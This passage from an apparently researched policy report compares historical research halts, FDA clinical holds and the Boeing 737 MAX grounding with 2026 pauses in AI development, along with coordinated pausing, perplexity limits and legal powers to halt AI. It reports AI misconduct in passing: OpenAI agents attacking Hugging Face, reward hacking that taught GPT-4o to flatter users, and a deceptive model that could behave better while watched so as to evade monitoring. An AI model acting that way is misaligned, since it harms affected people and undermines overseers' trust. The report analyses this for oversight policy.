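The best evidence of the drawbacks of a long restriction comes from an ethical dispute over human embryonic stem cells. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but researchers obtain them by destroying early embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on them, but only on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that laboratories keep growing. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the permitted lines, which made them less useful for developing treatments. States and private donors could still fund research on any line.

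Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost by restricting funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. They took 16 founding papers in the field and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by American authors from the rest. To estimate what would have happened without the restrictions, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields had breakthroughs in 1998, and American researchers were strong in both, but nobody had restricted funding for RNA interference. The techniques are also so different that stem-cell researchers could not easily switch to it.

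Compared with the pattern in RNA interference, American output on embryonic stem cells was about 51% lower in 2001 and 59% lower in 2002 and 2003. It recovered while the restriction was still in force. The gap was 29% between 2004 and 2007, and by the end of that period Furman and colleagues could no longer distinguish American output statistically from output elsewhere.

Researchers recovered by working around the federal funding policy. The 25 leading American universities returned almost to the expected level after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its work physically separate from anything that used federal money. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State funding had little to do with the start of the recovery,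 because the first state grants came only in December 2005.

The fall in 2001 came too early for the August policy alone to explain it. Research usually takes six months to a year to reach publication, so many of that year's papers reflect decisions made before the announcement. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty about what a new president would do contributed, and the new administration had also put NIH's plans to fund such research on hold. If so, some of the damage that people attribute to the policy was caused by the wait for it.

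The method has two limitations. When Furman and colleagues compared research on embryonic stem cells with other stem-cell research, the difference was clear only in 2002 and 2003, probably because some researchers had moved into the other work and narrowed the gap. Citations also measure how much research people publish, so they cannot show whether the lost papers would have led to a treatment.

President Obama reversed the restriction in March 2009. It had no test for restarting because the objection was moral, and no safety finding could have answered it. If a company halts an AI system for a mix of safety and reputational reasons that it doesn't state, its staff may likewise not know what evidence would let them resume.

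### Clinical holds

Drug regulation has a routine procedure for stopping and restarting trials. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company or university has to file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Testing may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA can block a trial, or stop one already under way, by ordering a clinical hold. A partial hold stops only some of the work, such as testing at the highest dose.

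The FDA can put a drug trial on hold if it exposes people to an unreasonable risk, if the researchers are not qualified, or if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk. In later stages, it can also stop a trial that is too badly designed to answer its question. Once a running trial is on hold, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it must stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

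The FDA has to explain its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing a hold. The company can take as long as it likes to answer every point, but once the FDA has a complete response, it has 30 days to lift the hold or explain what is still missing. None of the AI pauses of 2026 had a comparable deadline for the reviewers.

The FDA's drug centre placed holds on 125 of the 1,410 applications it received in 2013, or about 9%, according to a 2016 count by Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser of the agency. The public cannot easily count how many holds end in a restart, because the FDA keeps applications confidential. Outsiders rely on announcements by companies, which have more reason to publicise a restart than a dropped trial.

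The announced cases vary widely in length:

- In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its trials of a Covid-19 vaccine after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Regulators allowed the British trial to resume after six days and the American one after 47.
- In October 2021 the FDA stopped all of Allogene's cell-therapy trials after doctors found a chromosome abnormality in one patient's treated cells. Allogene reported three months later that neither its gene editing nor its manufacturing had caused the abnormality, and the FDA lifted the hold.
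- In 2019 the FDA partly halted a trial in which doctors injected a Novartis gene therapy into the spinal canal, because the treatment had caused nerve inflammation in animals. It lifted the hold in August 2021, after Novartis had done more animal studies.

The AstraZeneca case comes close to an experiment, because British and American regulators were considering the same illness. The FDA examined safety data from the company's trials around the world before it agreed to a restart. It reached the same conclusion as the British regulator about six weeks later, during a pandemic. The extra checking might have found a problem, but here it only delayed the restart.

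Neither review could have found the vaccine's most serious side effect, a rare clotting disorder that doctors recognised in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine. The disorder affected one or two people in every 100,000, and the trials had only tens of thousands of volunteers. The retailer faced the same limit when it tested its refund agent.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's best-selling airliner with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from that sensor made MCAS repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air jet until the plane crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

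The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not at first ground the Boeing 737 MAX. It issued a warning reminding pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades, an average of one every two or three years. The FAA may therefore have thought there was time to fix the software while the planes kept flying. Congress published the staff analysis a year later.

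The second crash came 132 days after the first, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX went down after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. About 390 aircraft stopped carrying passengers.

The FAA had relied on the daily risk being low and on pilots handling the fault correctly until the repair arrived. The expected harm per day was small compared with the expected harm over the fleet's lifetime, but each failure could kill everybody on board, and grounding the fleet during those months would have saved 157 lives.

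The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, far longer than it took to write a new version of MCAS, because reviewers kept finding other faults. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a failure in a flight computer's microprocessor could move the horizontal tail without any command. Boeing had to change the design so that the plane's two flight computers constantly check each other. Reviewers later found electrical wires to the tail so close together that a short circuit could have the same effect. Early in 2020, Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks of planes awaiting delivery.

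The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020 and set out what had to change. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilots. Airlines had to install the new software, separate the wires, test the sensors, and fly each plane once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid requiring. The FAA also began inspecting every new MAX itself, instead of leaving part of that job to Boeing's employees.

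Other authorities made their own decisions about the MAX's return. A panel with experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators had reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not kept the FAA fully informed about MCAS. The European regulator did its own review and did not let the MAX return to service until January 2021. Airlines in China did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. No MAX crashed between its return to service and the start of 2024.

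The grounding was probably a major reason the microprocessor and wiring faults were found, because reviewers re-examined the whole flight control system instead of only MCAS. It does not fully explain the repairs to MCAS, which Boeing had begun before the second crash. Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion in January 2020, ten months before American regulators let the plane return.

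On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had made no record of removing it, so no inspector knew to check.

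The 2019 grounding could not have revealed the missing bolts, because Boeing had not yet built that plane. But it might have done more about the working practices behind them. The debris in the fuel tanks had been a sign of careless factory work, but the restart conditions concerned the model's design, the condition of each aircraft and pilot training. In 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to properly train, guide and supervise its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

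The FAA handled this failure differently. The next day, it grounded 171 planes with the same kind of panel. After 18 days it approved an inspection method and let each plane return once it had passed. It also limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month until the company's quality control improved. The planes in service needed a quick physical check, and the slower reform of the factory could continue while they flew.

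### Scope, restart tests and reviewers

| Halt | Who imposed it | What stopped | Length | What ended it | Who judged that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Agreed containment rules | Mostly scientists in the field |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | The researchers | Work to make the virus spread between mammals | 1 year | Progress on rules in several countries | The same researchers |
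| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | White House | Federal money for some work on three kinds of virus | 38 months for the health department | A new review policy | Officials, advised by outside experts |
| Stem-cell funding, 2001 | President Bush | Federal money for newer cell lines | 7½ years | A new president | No safety reviewer |
| AstraZeneca's US trial, 2020 | AstraZeneca, then the FDA | New doses of the vaccine | 47 days | A review of safety data | FDA |
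| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | National regulators | All passenger flights | 20 months in the United States | Listed repairs, checks and training | FAA, with other regulators deciding separately |

Halts meant to fix a specific fault had the clearest tests for restarting. An airline could show that it had separated the wires, and an inspector could confirm it. Gain-of-function research could restart once officials adopted a policy, even if they had learned nothing new about whether the experiments were dangerous. Several AI pauses in 2026, including Anthropic's delay to pretraining, had tests more like the one for gain-of-function research.

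The 2014 pause also took longer because it began without a draft of the rules that would end it. Turning advice into policy took half of its 38 months. An AI developer can avoid most of that delay by writing its test for restarting a system before it needs one, and by giving its reviewers a deadline for each answer, as the FDA does.

Reviewers found the most problems when they didn't have to defend the original decision. FAA pilots found a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX that the company's engineers had missed. But the FAA had originally approved the plane, which is one reason foreign regulators wanted to do their own checks. The scientists who ended the halt on H5N1 research may have been right to do so, but outsiders had no particular reason to trust their judgment.

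AI differs from these cases in ways that make a long halt less useful. Engineers could trace the MAX's faults to particular wires, sensors and lines of software, and explain why they should not recur after the repair. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that nobody set by hand. Its developer can retrain it or put a filter in front of it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but can seldom identify the part that caused the failure. Regulators could also test the repaired plane against decades of written airliner standards, and AI has no standards as mature.

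AI products also change much faster than aircraft. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model about 15 months after launching it, so a review as long as the MAX's would probably finish after the model was obsolete. A long AI review therefore makes more sense if it examines how the developer trains, tests and monitors its models, because those methods carry over to the next model. The missing door bolts support this, since they resulted from the way Boeing built planes.

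Containment is a more promising idea to borrow. Biologists resumed recombinant DNA work in weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories, where they learned that it was safer than they had feared. OpenAI's offline training environment uses the same principle. But a deceptive AI model, unlike a bacterium, might behave better when it is being studied, so good results from a contained model are weaker evidence for release than good results from the mice in Rowe and Martin's laboratory.

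The FDA's approach to patients already on a drug resembles O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to keep a restricted model available to safety-critical customers. An AI developer could also follow the FDA in treating new and existing users differently, refusing new customers immediately and deciding case by case which existing ones would be safer staying on. To do this, the developer would need to know who depends on the system and for what. Companies that sell access through an API often don't know this, because their customers build products for people the company has no contact with.

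## Can one company pause while its rivals continue?

A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from stopping, while everyone, including the rivals that carry on, shares any gain in safety. The usual argument against a lone pause also holds that this gain is close to zero, because several developers are working towards similar models and the others would reach the same dangerous capabilities at almost the same date. Meanwhile, the company that stopped would lose customers, money and staff to them. If it was the most careful developer, less careful ones would then have the strongest models.

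Whether one company's pause reduces risk while its rivals continue depends on where the harm comes from. Some harm comes from accidents at a single company, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 5.9%. If one developer pauses its riskiest work and halves its own chance, the total falls to 4.9%, even if the other two change nothing. But if the other two speed up to take advantage and their chances rise to 2.5% each, the total returns to 5.9%.

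Other harm is possible as long as a capability is available anywhere. A criminal who wants help with hacking needs only one model that will give it, so withdrawing one of several equivalent models achieves little. Anthropic made this point when the government cut off Fable 5 even though weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. For this kind of harm, the argument against one company pausing alone is mostly correct.

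### One product or the next generation

The retailer that switched off its agent's refunds stopped its losses the same day, whatever other shops were doing. When a fault is confined to one product, the company that pauses it gets the full benefit, though it may lose some customers to rivals.

A large developer can often bear that cost. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. If one model earned a third of that, and half of its customers' work moved to Anthropic's other models while it was off, a 14-day pause would cost about $430 million, or 2.5% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A start-up with one product and a few months of cash might not survive a pause of the same length.

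Customers can leave quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage rather than regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). A pause therefore cuts income immediately, but customers who pay by use can also return as soon as the product is available again.

Pausing frontier development, by contrast, takes nothing from customers on the first day. The cost comes months later, when a rival has the better model. Anthropic's revenue growth gives some idea of the size of that cost. The former analyst Henry Blodget calculated that the monthly increase fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. thezvi attributes much of the third-quarter slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker relative to OpenAI's. The Irish Times also mentions the summer season, so the drop doesn't measure the cost of falling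 behind, but it does suggest that buyers notice a weaker model within months.

### What Anthropic disclosed about the cost

On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The company warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and put it behind its competitors.

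That warning confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Anthropic attached no figure to the risk, and companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks, an expert on share offerings told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI's leaders also gave no figure when they said their September pause had done real competitive harm.

Two other statements in the filing matter more for a lone pause. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to do much of its AI research. If so, rules that slow this use of AI, such as the 14-day wait, hold back the part of the business that Anthropic considers decisive. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled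 out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Another company's accident could therefore hurt Anthropic however careful it is, which gives it a financial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

Long computing contracts add to the cost of pausing. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. A pause in training would not reduce the bill, though Anthropic could use the machines for customers or safety research in the meantime.

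Amodei has given two estimates of the ground Anthropic lost. In one, the software blog Tech Trenches reports, he wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was holding back a release, and his statement is the clearest claim by any developer that caution weakened its competitive position. But it is a chief executive's estimate of his own company's loss, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the lead was.

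His other estimate is that the six-week delay to pretraining is "substantial". According to WPXI, he reasons that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead. These figures assume that the finished model is delayed by the full six weeks. The delay may be shorter, because smaller-scale work continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei wrote in a footnote that this work will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

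Rivals did carry on. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, closing at $106.45. Several other things were happening at the time, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward a pause.

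Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, 11% just after one o'clock and 15.9% at the close. That pattern fits buying ahead of the close, but it also fits investors reacting gradually to the news.

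The shares had been swinging widely before the essay. Anthropic sold them at $83 on 19 November, and they fell to $73.85 on the 25th. By the last close before the essay they had recovered to $91.88, a rise of 24% with no announcement of a delay. Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had put off pretraining by more than a month. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, the gain on 30 November was roughly $260 billion, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly be worth. The price shows at most that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

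### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new rules the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

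Anthropic's policy change applies the argument against pausing alone. The blogger eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, notes that the new policy describes some future safeguards as difficult or impossible without industry-wide collective action. If a safeguard works only when every company adopts it, a company that pauses until the safeguard exists could wait indefinitely while its rivals continue.

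The new condition makes a pause most likely when a company has a long lead and can stop without losing first place. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to rush, the policy no longer requires a pause. By Amodei's account, American developers are usually in a close race, so the policy would seldom require Anthropic to stop. The November delay therefore went further than the February policy seems to require.

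Dropping a promise one would not keep has some merit. But the old pledge also gave rivals a reason to be patient, because a company is more willing to wait if it believes the others would too. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic's later offer to slow down if every rival did the same as a pledge it will never have to keep. That is true if only Anthropic makes the offer. If every developer made it, and somebody could verify that each was complying, the offers together would amount to an agreement.

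### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such an agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme for frontier developers has five steps:

1. Somebody tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
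5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

With the third step, a developer can disclose a danger in its own model without giving its rivals a lead.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a joint pause, which differ in what makes rivals join. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and that case can illustrate each version. In the voluntary version, OpenAI publishes the result and pauses, then relies on public pressure to make the others follow. This is close to what happened, and nothing obliged any rival to stop. In the second version, the developers have signed an agreement beforehand, so a result like Astra's commits all of them to pause the work the agreement covers. In the third, they all use the same auditor and have accepted in advance that if one of them fails a test, the rest must stop too. The auditor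 tests Astra and notifies its other clients. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, so a company that carries on is breaking the law.

| Version | What makes rivals pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore it, or never publish its results |
| Agreement | A contract among developers | Antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | Terms accepted in advance | Developers may choose a more lenient auditor |
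| Legal duty | Enforcement by the state | Needs a law, which binds only the companies it can reach |

Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. An agreement among the leading developers to hold back their best models looks a lot like that, whatever the motive. The second version is the most at risk legally. The third could have the same problem if a court saw the auditor as a go-between for rivals. The first is safer because each company decides for itself, but it gives the least assurance. A legal duty avoids most of this problem, since the companies would be following an order rather than making a deal. Alaga and Schuett consider antitrust the most important obstacle to their scheme. Three years later, Amodei still described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

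The shared auditor has a different weakness. Auditing is profitable, so other firms will enter the market unless the law names a single auditor. A developer would then look for an auditor strict enough to be respectable but lenient enough to mostly accept the company's own view of its models. A failure found by one auditor would no longer stop another's clients, so the auditors would need a pausing agreement among themselves, and they would be competing for customers just as developers do. Clients could also sue an auditor for profits lost during a pause it ordered.

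By late 2026, METR had examined the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which made it something like a shared auditor for the industry. This partly answers the objection, because at least two rivals had accepted the same outside auditor. But METR could not stop either company when it found a problem at the other.

All four versions also need a way to decide which work is "related". If one company's model fails a hacking test, a rival might have to stop every model of similar strength, or only those it trains in a similar way. There is no accepted way to measure how similar models from different developers are. Models that a company supplies privately to one client are another gap, because the public and rivals may not know they exist.

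### Shared limits

In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing development jointly, which he calls pacing. In his three-step plan, each developer first admits embedded evaluators, who can verify that it keeps its promises. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The next month it told investors in its filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

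Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so there was little to study. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

A shared limit needs a number that everyone can measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers usually give its logarithm, which is the same thing as the pretraining loss:

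log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens would score 0.77. A lower score means better prediction.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to one that scored about 0.76. He expects more sudden changes at around 0.68 to 0.70 but can't say what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and stay within them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he set no first limit and no date. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819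 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test text, but no company has accepted a limit so far.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models:

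| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Kaplan also worries that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score. That is how GPT-4o learned to flatter users. He prefers to combine several measures, including capability tests on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before it helps build the next model.

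Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse and so stay within the limit. They still think a limit would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then shift some computing power away from making models more capable. In their example, the share used to make models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Companies would accept this more easily than a halt, because they could sell more of their current products during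 the slowdown.

The weak point of a pause is the definition of capabilities research, because a company that has to cut this research will be tempted to call it something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that does advance capabilities. They accept that no definition can match exactly what makes a model stronger. Perplexity is a clear number but measures only part of the progress, while computing use covers more of it but somebody has to judge each case.

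### The critics and the replies

Tech Trenches considers the pauses marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic released products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk in October and to the public as a sign of leadership in November.

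Some of this is persuasive, but the blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, also rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic had made a real and continuing sacrifice that spring for one of its safety positions. thezvi, who is often harsh about the company, thinks the filing played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The fairest conclusion is that the delay was real, but what Anthropic gave up by it is unknown. Customers could not have noticed the delay, so Anthropic's commercial success so far is little evidence of whether it would accept a pause that hurt it.

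Others find the pauses far too short. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thought would make a large difference. Larsen and Dean estimate that their scheme, which would start in January 2027 and cap capabilities research at 15% of computing, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, and they think even that is most likely not enough. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, since his objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

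Amodei replies that a company in a close race can manage only a short delay alone. This reasonably explains why Anthropic stopped for only six weeks, but it doesn't mean six weeks is enough. Both sides conclude that a longer delay has to be a joint one, so they agree more than they seem to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that halting and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder, and he prefers adjusting the speed over stopping. He also thinks nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

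One concern about a joint delay is that it would protect the companies already in the lead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules aimed at developers who can afford large legal teams let those developers write the rules and keep out competitors. Tech Trenches similarly argues that government tests, resident evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days are a modest overhead for a company that has just raised $81 billion, but a heavy one for a newcomer.

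Amodei's proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would not affect most start-ups. That answers Le Pogam's objection for a company like Argil, but not for the few companies trying to catch up with Anthropic, the competitors it has most reason to fear. Shared limits would be easier to trust if someone other than the leading companies chose the numbers.

The last objection is that China would gain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes benefit from theft. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material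 to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the American lead over China and perhaps widen it, while limits on computing or automated research would shrink it but probably not eliminate it. This reasoning depends on American companies acting together. If only Anthropic withholds a model, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's.

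## Who can order a pause, and who can check it?

A shared limit on AI development needs someone who can tell whether a company has broken it and someone who can stop the company if it has. European law gives officials some power to take AI products out of use. American officials have had to rely on laws written for other purposes. Outsiders trying to check the pauses of 2026 mostly saw what the companies chose to show them.

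### European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for legally sold AI on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI that acts as a safety part in products like medical devices. If the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has reason to think that the system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and to tell the organisations that use it.

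Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work. If a deployer has reason to think a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the national authority. An employer that sees its screening software rejecting qualified women would have to stop using it, even if the provider insisted the software was sound.

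This is close to a compulsory production pause with a low trigger, since the deployer needs only a reason for concern, not proof of harm. But Article 26 sets no test the deployer must meet before restarting the system. The Act also requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can halt them safely with a stop button or something similar. The online retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, because refunds are not among the uses the Act lists.

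Companies were due to follow most of these rules from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until December 2027, the employer in the example has no duty under the AI Act to suspend the software, though discrimination and data protection law still apply. Italy's regulator relied on data protection law when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

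General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

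There is no public report of the Commission restricting a model in the first four months. It may have raised concerns privately, since the Act allows it to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider first and then make the provider's promises binding. The power suits a production pause better than a training pause, because a company can withdraw or recall only a model already on the market.

### American law

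No American law gives officials a general power to stop an AI model because it is unsafe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot order a halt. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

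SB 53 makes a promise to pause slightly more binding, because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore still drop a pledge like the one Anthropic dropped in February whenever it wanted.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Legislators passed a version in 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban. Illinois also relies on disclosure but adds outside audits.

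President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Ten days later, when the government wanted to stop Fable 5, it used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called that awkward, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). His bill would require developers to report incidents and plan responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown.

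The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September, adds no legal power. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
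- A board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. It has still had some effect, because OpenAI cited it as one reason for letting in outside assessors in November. But if a company ignores its auditor's findings, nobody outside the company can use the accord to stop it.

A court might be able to order a pause. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which are much older and broader grounds than any AI law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation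 by each of the two named defendants, the total would be about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI.

The state's request for an injunction matters far more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could in principle bar certain tests until the company has better safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court had ruled on the claims when the reports appeared, and a ruling could take years.

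### Amodei's proposal

Amodei has asked for stronger powers twice in 2026. In June he wrote that if frontier models fail compulsory safety tests, "their release should be blocked or reversed" (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Reversing a release would mean taking a model away from people who already use it. He compared AI with aviation, where the FAA can ground an aircraft already in service.

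The November essay extends the government's role to work inside the companies. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, Amodei wants a law with five parts:

1. Developers assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. They also report serious incidents.
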